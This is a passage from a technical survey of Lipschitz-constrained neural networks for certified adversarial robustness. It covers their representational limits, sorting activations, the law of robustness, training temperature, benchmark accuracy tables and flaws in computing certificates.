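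Norm control may be most promising when combined with adversarial training. Cisse and colleagues found that Parseval networks trained on adversarial examples were more robust than networks with either method alone. In 2019, Farzan Farnia and colleagues proposed combining adversarial training with spectral normalisation, arguing that limiting the layers' norms should help robustness carry over from training pictures to new ones. The gap between 93% and 44% in Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network shows how large such a gain could be. Liang and Huang's results do not rule out this gain, because they applied their penalties only to networks trained on unaltered pictures.

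## Whether a small constant limits what a classifier can represent

Liang and Huang also object that small global constants may rule out functions that a network needs, and so lower its accuracy. Their example is $1/x$ on the interval from 0.5 to 1, where the slope gets as steep as 4. While $1/x$ falls from 2 to 1, a 1-Lipschitz function can fall by at most 0.5, so its error must be at least 0.25 at one end or the other. The line $2.25-x$ achieves this minimum, with a maximum error of exactly 0.25.

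A small Lipschitz constant limits what a network can represent in regression, where the output is itself the answer. A classifier only needs the right class to have the highest score. Suppose the task is to decide whether $1/x$ is above 1.5. The score $1/x-1.5$ has constant 4, and dividing it by 4 gives a score with constant 1 and the same sign at every $x$. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores of any ordinary feedforward network by its constant likewise gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and robustness.

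Training with cross-entropy loss keeps raising a network's constant even after every label is right, because scaling up the scores still lowers the loss. The large constants of ordinary networks are therefore not evidence that classification needs them. Béthune and colleagues prove that the constant of any network must grow to infinity as this loss approaches zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%.

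### The score with the largest certificates

Dividing the score by its Lipschitz constant leaves the decisions unchanged, but the certified radius can be much smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. At $x=0.6$, a quarter of $1/x-1.5$ gives a certified radius of about 0.042, while the boundary, at $x=2/3$, is 0.067 away. The score $2/3-x$ also has constant 1 and makes the same decisions, but its certified radius at 0.6 is the full 0.067.

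This better score is a signed distance function: the distance to the decision boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Leino and colleagues' proof about finite sets of points used the same function, divided by the attack radius. No other 1-Lipschitz score with the same boundary can give a larger certificate anywhere. If $b$ is the boundary point nearest to $x$, a continuous score $F$ is 0 at $b$, and so

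$$|F(x)|=|F(x)-F(b)|\le\|x-b\|.$$

For the signed distance, this inequality is an equality at every $x$. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and points directly towards or away from the boundary, so an attacker can reach the boundary in a single gradient step of length $|F(x)|$. This gives the attacker little advantage, because the certificate already gives the exact distance. Brau and colleagues add a partial converse useful to designers. If a smooth score has a gradient of length exactly 1 on an open region around its boundary, it equals the signed distance near that boundary.

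Béthune and colleagues use this function in their Proposition 1 to show that any two-class classifier whose classes are both closed sets has a 1-Lipschitz score with the same decisions and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Two closed classes with no point in common cannot fill the whole cube of valid pixel values, so the proposition, like the earlier theorems, is about separated data. The division argument does not require a gap between the classes, but it starts from an existing network.

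A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not restrict the shape of the decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to the fourth iteration of a Koch snowflake, a curve with ever smaller spikes. They also trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Random labels are unrelated to the pictures, so the network must have memorised them. 1-Lipschitz networks can therefore fit difficult data, but accuracy alone doesn't show how large the margins were, and they may have been tiny.

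### What ReLU layers of norm 1 cannot compute

Designers who want a guaranteed Lipschitz constant usually build the network from layers of norm at most 1. Such networks cannot compute every 1-Lipschitz function. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, show that they cannot compute the absolute value. As described earlier, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes it with a product bound of 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is also 2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which Huster and colleagues use.

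No ReLU network of any depth can represent $|x|$ with a product bound below 2. Huster and colleagues prove this using the intrinsic variability of a unit's output as the input moves along a line, which is the total size of the changes in slope plus the sizes of the slopes at the far left and far right. It is $0+1+1=2$ for the input $x$ itself and $2+1+1=4$ for $|x|$. Applying ReLU never increases it, and the variability of a weighted sum of units is at most the sum of their variabilities weighted by the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU network with a product bound of $k$ therefore has a variability of at most $2k$, which must be at least 4 to represent $|x|$.

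Functions that oscillate need a larger product bound. The sine function also has Lipschitz constant 1, but its slope goes from 1 to −1 and back in every period, which adds 4 to the variability. To match ten periods exactly, a ReLU network needs a product bound of at least 21.

Dividing a classifier's scores by a positive constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but the limit on what these networks can represent still affects its certificates. Put one class at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ and the other at $x=0$. The score $|x|-\tfrac12$ has constant 1 and certifies a radius of $\tfrac12$ at all three points. A ReLU network with a product bound of 1 can compute half of that score, $\tfrac12|x|-\tfrac14$, which makes the same decisions but certifies only $\tfrac14$. No such network can certify a larger radius at all three points. To certify a radius of $m$ at each, the score must fall by $2m$ between −1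 and 0 and rise by $2m$ between 0 and 1. Its slope must therefore be $-2m$ or lower somewhere and $2m$ or higher somewhere else, which requires a variability of at least $8m$. Since the limit is 2, $m$ can be at most $\tfrac14$.

Huster and colleagues say that their limit also applies to the Euclidean norm, based on the incorrect claim that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ norm. For example, a column with two entries of 1 has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.

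*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a separate proof for the Euclidean case. The proof covers networks with one output, layers of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that act on each number separately, never decrease and have Lipschitz constant at most 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The absolute value function has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 but is not linear, so no such network can compute it.

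When every layer has spectral norm at most 1, no layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes back from the output to the input, so any length lost along the way cannot be recovered. In the absolute-value network, scaling both layers to spectral norm 1 makes the output weights $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, a vector of length 1. For positive $x$ the second ReLU unit is off, which leaves $(1,0)/\sqrt2$, of length 0.71. Multiplying by the input weights, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, then gives a slope of $\tfrac12$. A ReLU layer preserves the gradient's length only if every unit that receives a nonzero gradient is on, and those units then pass their inputs through unchanged.

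Anil and colleagues saw signs of this in trained networks. They trained ReLU networks on MNIST with the Lipschitz constant capped at 10, but the largest stretch they measured at the training images was closer to 8. With tighter caps, more units were active for most images. In the worst case, about 10% were active for every image and so added no nonlinearity.

### Sorting activations

Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that splits the numbers in a layer into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin, which is the pairwise sorting that Leino and colleagues used. Near almost every input, sorting reorders the numbers in one fixed way, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the $\ell_p$ norm of every gradient for every $p$. Sorting is still nonlinear, because the reordering differs between inputs.

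The network can now represent the absolute value with both layers at spectral norm 1. With the same input weights as before, the two units receive $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$. Sorting gives $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, and the output weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ combine these into $|x|$.

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set. The result holds for input changes measured in any $\ell_p$ norm, provided the layers satisfy certain limits. For Euclidean changes, every row of the first weight matrix must have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and every later matrix must have an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at most 1.

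The proof relies on two properties of the class of networks. First, for any two inputs, and any two values no further apart than the inputs, some network in the class must take those values at those inputs. A single linear layer can do this. Second, the class must contain the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. A network can compute these by running the two members side by side, sorting their outputs and keeping the larger or the smaller. A version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation, then completes the proof.

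The choice of norm matters in the second step. Running two networks side by side means stacking their first matrices, which cannot raise the largest row sum but can raise the spectral norm, as the column of two ones shows. The proof therefore fails when every layer's spectral norm is limited, which is how most people build these networks. Anil and colleagues left that case open, although their experiments had not found a 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. Béthune and colleagues define their networks with the norms from the theorem but train with orthogonal matrices, because these worked best in practice. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still describe the transfer to the Euclidean setting as "not immediate". Most classifiers have several outputs, and for such networks Anil and colleagues extend the result only to the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

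ReLU can also work if the layers have a different form. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The absolute value takes one such layer,

$$|x|=x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Bounding the two terms separately would give a constant of 3, so the designer has to prove that the sum as a whole never stretches distances. The CPL layers mentioned earlier are constructed so that this holds.

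The GroupSort theorem does not limit network size. To see how much size matters, Anil and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a cone of slope 1 in many dimensions, on a task where a perfect cone scores 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
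| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MaxMin networks can compute the same functions as networks that use full sorting, because MaxMin layers can reproduce a full sort by repeatedly swapping neighbours. But that takes many layers, and at the same depth MaxMin networks cannot compute everything that full-sort networks can. However, Anil and colleagues found that networks with full sorting were often harder to train.

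### A certificate that shrinks with the number of inputs

For attacks measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the loss from ordinary layers can be far larger than the factor of 2 in the absolute-value example. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, study inputs made of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two such inputs are at an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1, so every labelling allows a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a certified radius of $\tfrac12$. They prove that networks of norm-1 layers, with any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each number separately, can fall far short of this. For every labelling rule that depends only on how many of the inputs are 1, and that uses both labels, there is a dataset on which no such network certifies a radius above

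$$\frac1{2d}.$$

For example, the logical OR labels the all-zero input "no" and the $d$ inputs with a single 1 "yes". The score $\max_i x_i-\tfrac12$ certifies a radius of $\tfrac12$ at each of these $d+1$ inputs.

Consider a unit in the first layer of a norm-1 network. Switching on input $i$ changes the unit's weighted sum by $w_i$. The absolute values of these weights add up to at most 1, so the sizes of the $d$ possible changes do too, and the activation cannot enlarge any of them. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such units, again with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, so the same limit holds there and in every later layer, including the output. At least one of the $d$ switches therefore changes the score by at most $1/d$. Since that switch also takes the score from "no" to "yes", the score is within $1/(2d)$ of zero either before or after it.

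With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit for these networks is about 0.0006, whereas 0.5 is otherwise possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such networks do badly even on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The theorem applies only to particular datasets, and MNIST may not be one of them.

The theorem limits how much robustness can be certified more than how robust a classifier can be. An unconstrained ReLU network can compute $\max_i x_i-\tfrac12$ exactly. Scaling its layers down to norm 1 leaves every decision unchanged, so the classifier still withstands any input change smaller than $\tfrac12$. But the scaling shrinks its scores so much that the certificate covers only changes of at most $1/(2d)$.

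Zhang and colleagues also show that, on inputs between 0 and 1, a norm-1 network of this kind approximates the maximum of $d$ numbers with a worst-case error of at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2d}$. For 100 numbers this bound is 0.495, while a network that always outputs $\tfrac12$ has a worst-case error of 0.5.

Sorting avoids the problem, since sorting $d$ numbers also finds the largest. A MaxMin network can find it by comparing numbers in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 numbers. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that some other functions of $d$ zeros and ones need a MaxMin network whose depth grows in proportion to $d$. They contrast this with networks whose units output the $\ell_\infty$ distance between their input and a stored vector, which can represent every function of this kind with two layers.

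### The law of robustness

A different kind of limit depends on the number of parameters, whatever the activation. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have a Euclidean constant of at least the order of

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

They call this the law of robustness. It rests on several assumptions:

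- The examples are independent, and the inputs have a length of about 1 and spread out in all $d$ dimensions, as points drawn evenly from a sphere do. Bubeck and Sellke call the exact condition isoperimetry, and a mixture of not too many such clusters is also allowed.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise that the inputs do not determine. The network fits them more closely than the noise level, which means that it has memorised some of the noise.
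- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes to them cause only limited changes in the output. Otherwise one parameter could store a whole dataset in its digits.

The proof uses the fact that in high dimensions a function with constant $L$ takes almost the same value at nearly all inputs, with typical differences of about $L/\sqrt d$. The chance that one such fixed function matches the noise on $n$ examples is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can compute something like $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to match, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, which is the law solved for $p$.

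CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 dimensions each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. The formula gives about 55 for a network with 50,000 parameters, 12 for 1 million, 3.7 for 11 million (roughly the size of ResNet-18) and 1 for 154 million. A network can often memorise the labels with about as many parameters as there are examples, but by this estimate it needs about $d$ times as many to do so smoothly.

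These numbers only illustrate the formula, which leaves out constant factors, logarithms and a factor for how closely the network fits the noise. Real pictures also vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. With an effective dimension of 50, the figure for 11 million parameters would fall from 3.7 to about 0.5.

The law gives only a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant. A network with a billion parameters can still have an arbitrarily large constant, and the proof does not show how to train a network with a small one. The global constant can also be large in a perfectly robust network.

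The law does not contradict the 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels, because it applies to outputs close to the labels −1 and 1, while a classifier can classify correctly with much smaller scores. If a 1-Lipschitz network separates the classes with scores of ±0.01, scaling them up to ±1 raises its Lipschitz constant to 100.

### Existence, architecture and training

Huster and colleagues wrote that Lipschitz-based methods "suffer from some representational limitations", and Béthune and colleagues quote this as a misconception. The two papers disagree less than the quotation suggests, because they address different questions. Whether a suitable function exists is a separate question from whether a given architecture can compute that function within the architecture's norm limits, and from whether training finds it.

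They agree that a robust classifier with a modest global constant exists when the data are separated. Huster and colleagues give their own proof, with certified radii of up to half the distance between the classes. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at a Euclidean distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so a certified radius of 2.29 is possible in principle for those images.

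The limitations that Huster and colleagues described come from the architecture, a ReLU network whose only guarantee is a product of layer norms. Replacing ReLU with a sorting activation removes these limitations for two separated classes, at least with the norms in Anil and colleagues' theorem. If a network stays within 0.01 of the signed distance everywhere, its certificates are at most 0.01 smaller than the best possible.

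How well a network trains is a separate question from what it can represent. When Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound of a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST, the certified radii grew at first and then stopped growing, while accuracy fell. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, and extra layers helped little. Huster and colleagues concluded that these networks were underfitting and needed more expressive power. Béthune and colleagues' sorting network did not underfit, since it memorised random labels. They attribute part of the accuracy that 1-Lipschitz networks usually lose to the default settings of the training loss.

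A function that fits the training pictures may still do poorly on new ones. Huster and colleagues expect this of the function in their existence proof, and it may also be true of Leino and colleagues' construction.

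## What enforcing small constants costs in accuracy

An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 93% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. In *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), limiting the network's Lipschitz constant to 1 reduced accuracy to 63%. Raising the limit to 4 recovered half of the lost accuracy and also made the network more robust. Dividing that network's scores by 4 reduces its constant to 1 without changing its predictions, so the stricter limit also allows this better classifier, but training under that limit did not produce it. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore depends on how the constrained network is trained.

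### How designers fix the constant

Most methods train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute the layer's weights $W$ from it, using a formula that keeps the norm of $W$ at or below 1 for any $\theta$. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes several such formulas.

**Orthogonal layers** preserve the length of every change. One way to get them is to take $W=\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$. With two inputs, $\theta-\theta^\top$ has the form

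$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $a$, so training can choose only the angle. Another way is to repeat the Parseval update with $\beta=\tfrac12$ until the matrix is practically orthogonal. Each repetition changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$, which takes 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

**Rescaled layers** shrink the weights just enough. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. A method called AOL instead divides each column $i$ of $\theta$ by the square root of

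$$D_i=\sum_j\big|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\big|.$$

For the matrix with rows $(1\;\;1)$ and $(0\;\;1)$, the sums $D_i$ are 2 and 3. Dividing the columns by $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt3$ changes the singular values from 1.62 and 0.62 to 1 and 0.41. Spectral normalisation would give 1 and 0.38. AOL does not require computing singular values, because dividing each column by $\sqrt{D_i}$ always brings the norm to 1 or less.

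**Residual layers** with a fixed bound add a correction to their input. CPL computes

$$x-\frac{2}{s^2}\,\theta^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b),$$

where $s$ is the spectral norm of $\theta$. Suppose the input changes by $h$ and the ReLU outputs change by $u$. Because ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, $u\cdot(\theta h-u)\ge0$. The squared length of the output change is therefore

$$\Big\|h-\frac{2}{s^2}\theta^\top u\Big\|^2\le\|h\|^2-\frac{4}{s^2}\,u\cdot(\theta h-u)\le\|h\|^2.$$

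The layer therefore never stretches a distance. The earlier formula for the absolute value, $x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, is the case $\theta=-1$.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not always give an orthogonal convolution. Some methods build the kernel from smaller orthogonal pieces. Others use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. The convolution has norm at most 1 exactly when each of these matrices does.

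A third group of methods changes the optimiser. The weights start orthogonal, and each training step moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices, so they stay orthogonal. LipNeXt, a 2026 design for networks with over a billion parameters, does this and also replaces convolutions with rotations of the channels and fixed shifts of the image.

### Training for larger margins

With the constant fixed, only a larger margin can enlarge a certificate. To certify a Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$, a network with constant $L$ needs a margin above $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$. The hinge loss,

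$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2L\varepsilon-M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the correct class's lead over its best rival, penalises every picture that falls short. For $L=1$ and the usual radius on CIFAR-10, 36/255 or about 0.14, the required margin is about 0.2. A common alternative subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before applying cross-entropy, so the class has to win by more than the offset to be clearly ahead. BRONet, a design from 2025, also reduces the reward for margins that already exceed the target comfortably, which leaves more of the network's limited slope for other pictures.

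Even plain cross-entropy has a setting that matters. Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a number $\tau$, the loss temperature, before computing the loss. (Brau and colleagues divide by the temperature, so their high values correspond to low ones here.) For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, the loss is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big).$$

Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by $\tau$ has the same effect on training as allowing a constant of $\tau$ with the usual loss.

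Consider a misclassified picture with $yf(x)=-0.1$ and a correctly classified one with $yf(x)=1$. At temperature $\tau=0.1$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score is only 6% larger for the first picture than for the second, so training gives almost as much weight to enlarging a safe margin as to correcting an error. The gradient is about twice as large for the first picture at $\tau=1$, and more than 400 million times as large at $\tau=20$. Raising the temperature therefore shifts the emphasis from enlarging the average margin to classifying the training pictures correctly. Béthune and colleagues prove that the opposite extreme, maximising the average signed score, can leave an error rate close to 50% even when the classes do not overlap.

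The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a small 1-Lipschitz network trained on all 50,000 images without augmentation. All numbers except the temperature are percentages. The radii are Euclidean, and the attack is gradient-based and uses the same norm.

| Temperature | Unaltered | Certified at 36/255 | Attacked at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Attacked at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
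| 0.5 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 53.5 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 56.8 | 13.1 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 52.5 | 2.0 | 38.8 |

Software libraries use a temperature of 1 by default. Raising it to 4 improves ordinary accuracy by 11 points and also raises accuracy under attack at both radii. Certified accuracy falls by less than half a point at the smaller radius, but from 29.3% to 13.1% at the larger one. The best temperature therefore depends on the radius and on whether one needs a proof of robustness.

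With data augmentation and a tuned loss, an even smaller network reached 88.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures. This shows that 1-Lipschitz networks can be accurate, but not that they can be both accurate and certifiably robust, because Béthune and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls as a network is tuned for higher accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### An orthogonal network outside its design

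Liang and Huang point to an orthogonal convolutional network that Qiyang Li and others published in 2019. It classified 72.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 8.4% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255. The attack's norm and radius make this weaker evidence against fixing the constant than it first appears.

The network's orthogonal layers control Euclidean distances, and its designers trained it to resist Euclidean changes of about 36/255. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times as much. If all 3,072 input values shift equally, each can shift by at most 0.65/255 before the change exceeds the Euclidean radius of 36/255. To certify a radius of 1.74, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 would need a margin of about 2.5, whereas 0.2 is enough for 36/255.

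The result shows that robustness to small Euclidean changes does not extend to much larger ones. It is poor evidence that orthogonal layers do harm, since the networks that Liang and Huang trained with norm penalties had almost zero accuracy under the same attack. Nor does it show that a constant of 1 rules out robustness at this distance, because the distances that Huster and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 pictures leave room for certified radii of up to 2.29 around most of them. Still, a network trained for a Euclidean radius of 0.14 is a poor defense against attacks of this kind. Adversarial training for the norm the attack uses does far better, with 44% to 49% accuracy in the experiments of Yang and colleagues.

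### Certified accuracy since 2021

In 2021, Leino and colleagues certified 58.4% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 7 points more than the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee. Of every 100 pictures, their network misclassified 23 without any attack, and an attack changed its answer on about 8 more. It certified 58, and it classified the other 11 correctly under attack but could not certify them. An ordinary network of the same design classified 85.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, almost 9 points more than theirs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap was only 0.4 points, and their network classified 35.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and certified 22.4%.

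Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each picture, certified 64.2% on CIFAR-10. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying the 10,000 test pictures took about ten hours, compared with less than half a second for the network of Leino and colleagues.

Chiron and colleagues give a more recent comparison, again without additional data. All their networks are versions of ResNet-18, and the attack is AutoAttack in the Euclidean norm. The certified and attacked columns use different radii, so the certified figure can be higher than the attacked one.

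| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered (%) | Attacked at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 61.9 | – |
| Constant 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Constant 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Constant 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Constant 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Constant 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

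A constant of 4 gives better results than a constant of 1 in every column. Raising it further improves accuracy but reduces robustness. With a constant of 128, the certificates are nearly useless, but the network still withstands the attack on a third of the pictures, while an ordinary network withstands it on almost none. This suggests that even a loose limit can make a network harder to fool, although the two designs differ in more than the constant.

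LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) chooses the constant by calibration. In a calibrated classifier, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. After each pass through the training data, LiST finds the number $T$ that would best calibrate the network on held-out pictures if the scores were divided by it, then divides the permitted constant by $T$. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. Runs that started at constants between 0.01 and 10 all ended within 3% of one another, near 35.

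This saves a search over constants, but a calibrated network is not necessarily the most robust. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge this and use the offset to move towards larger margins. Their certified figure for plain LiST is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives about 25% at the same constant.

On CIFAR-100, plain LiST reached 57.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 21.3% under attack at radius 0.5, and 10.4% certified at 36/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 42.8%, 21.5% and 12.9%. The LiST network is more accurate than the 2021 network but certifies far fewer pictures, so neither accuracy nor the certified percentage alone would fairly measure progress.

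Adversarial training is still the better choice in this comparison if a proof is not required. Its accuracy is 10 points higher than that of LiST with the offset on unaltered pictures, and about 9 points higher under attack. However, its 61.9% under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas the certified figures hold against every attack within their radius if the computed constant is correct.

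Both approaches benefit from generated training images. Brau and colleagues report that images from diffusion models have raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8 points. They also report that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, 74%, came from a network trained adversarially on 300 million generated images. That figure is for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so it isn't comparable to the Euclidean figures above.

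### Transformers with an enforced constant

Transformers lose much more accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Laker Newhouse and others trained a small transformer with a bound of 2 that reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. A larger one, trained on internet text with a bound below 1,000, predicted 21% of the next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. Matching the 39% of an ordinary model required a bound above $10^{260}$.

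A bound that large certifies nothing, but the true constant may be far smaller, so the experiment does not show that good language models need such a large one. The enforced limits did let these models train stably without some of the normalisation that transformers usually need. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why a gap remains

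Four explanations are common: loose bounds, poor optimisation, too little capacity and too little data.

Loose bounds matter when training favours accuracy. At a temperature of 8, Béthune and colleagues certified 2% of the pictures at radius 108/255, while their attack left the predictions for 38.8% unchanged. At a temperature of 0.25, the two figures were within about 5 points of each other. In Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, even a perfect certificate could have added at most 11 points to the certified accuracy, because errors and successful attacks account for the other 31 points missing from 100%.

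Most of the evidence on the other three comes from Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024). They trained a 1-Lipschitz network with an offset of $\sqrt2$, which sets a target certified radius of 1, about seven times the usual one. After 3,000 passes through the data, the network certified nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images at that radius, but did much worse on test images. It therefore had the capacity to be robust on the training set, and optimisation eventually achieved this. By contrast, the ReLU networks of Huster and colleagues underfitted even the training images.

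Béthune and colleagues' results with a network that memorised random CIFAR-100 labels support this. Trained with cross-entropy, the network was certifiably robust on 38% of the training pictures at a radius of 36/255. Trained with a loss that rewards margins more directly, it was certifiably robust on 91%, but its accuracy on new pictures was 1%, no better than guessing.

The architecture does not seem to prevent ordinary generalisation either. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network design reached either 93.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss, but they could not get both at once.

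They argue that the obstacle is a lack of data, and prove that it can be in an extreme case. Suppose that each input has 22 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and that an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. One more coordinate encodes the label as a tiny number, say 0.001 or −0.001. An ordinary classifier can read that coordinate and make no mistakes. An attacker can set it to 0 with a tiny change, so a robust classifier must learn the rule. But 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations, and the classifier can only guess the rest. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

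CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert split the pictures into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of the test pictures correctly. With only the 16 strongest, which contain 72% of the variance, it reached 43%. Much of the information that helps an ordinary classifier is in faint detail that a small change can overwrite.

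In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of training images raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Training ran longer on the smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation equal. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

However, the effect of more data depends on the loss. In Béthune and colleagues' table, going from half of CIFAR-10 to all of it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 3.2 points at a temperature of 4, but by only 1.0 at the default of 1. The lower temperature favors larger margins over fit, so additional examples help less.

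Too little training data is the best-supported explanation for the drop in accuracy that remains after tuning the loss function, at least on small images. It also fits the large gap between performance on training and test images in Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, whose Lipschitz constant was not fixed. Capacity could become the limit again with much larger datasets, as Prach and Lampert expect.

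### When the computed norm is too small

These certificates all divide by a computed constant, so a constant that is too small makes the certified radius too large. Many programs estimate a layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which starts with a vector $v$, repeatedly multiplies it by $W^\top W$, and returns the ratio $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$. That ratio never exceeds the true norm, so stopping early gives an underestimate.

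Take a layer that doubles its first input and leaves the second unchanged. Its norm is 2. Starting from $v=(0.01,\,1)$, the estimates are

$$1.000,\quad 1.002,\quad 1.04,\quad 1.37,\quad 1.90,\quad 1.99.$$

The first three estimates barely differ, so a program that stops when the estimate settles could stop there and certify a radius almost twice as large as it should be. Leino and colleagues say that one must run the method to convergence before certifying, but the example shows that the estimate can appear to have converged when it hasn't.

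Power iteration does not overestimate a layer's norm, apart from rounding error, so it can reveal layers that exceed their limit. Béthune and colleagues used it to check a published kind of orthogonal convolution and found that the layers, as implemented, had norms above their limit of 1.

A safe certificate needs an upper bound. Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues recommend, gives one by taking the Frobenius norm of repeated products of the matrix. For the same layer, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Computing it for $W^\top W$ and taking the square root gives 2.03, and one more round gives 2.001. The bounds approach 2 from above.

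Programming errors can be worse than early stopping. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the program published by Leino and colleagues. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last, which leaves the network's sensitivity essentially unchanged. The program then computed a tiny constant and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test pictures it certified. The program also certified, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal, and someone who knows the weights can search for such inputs.

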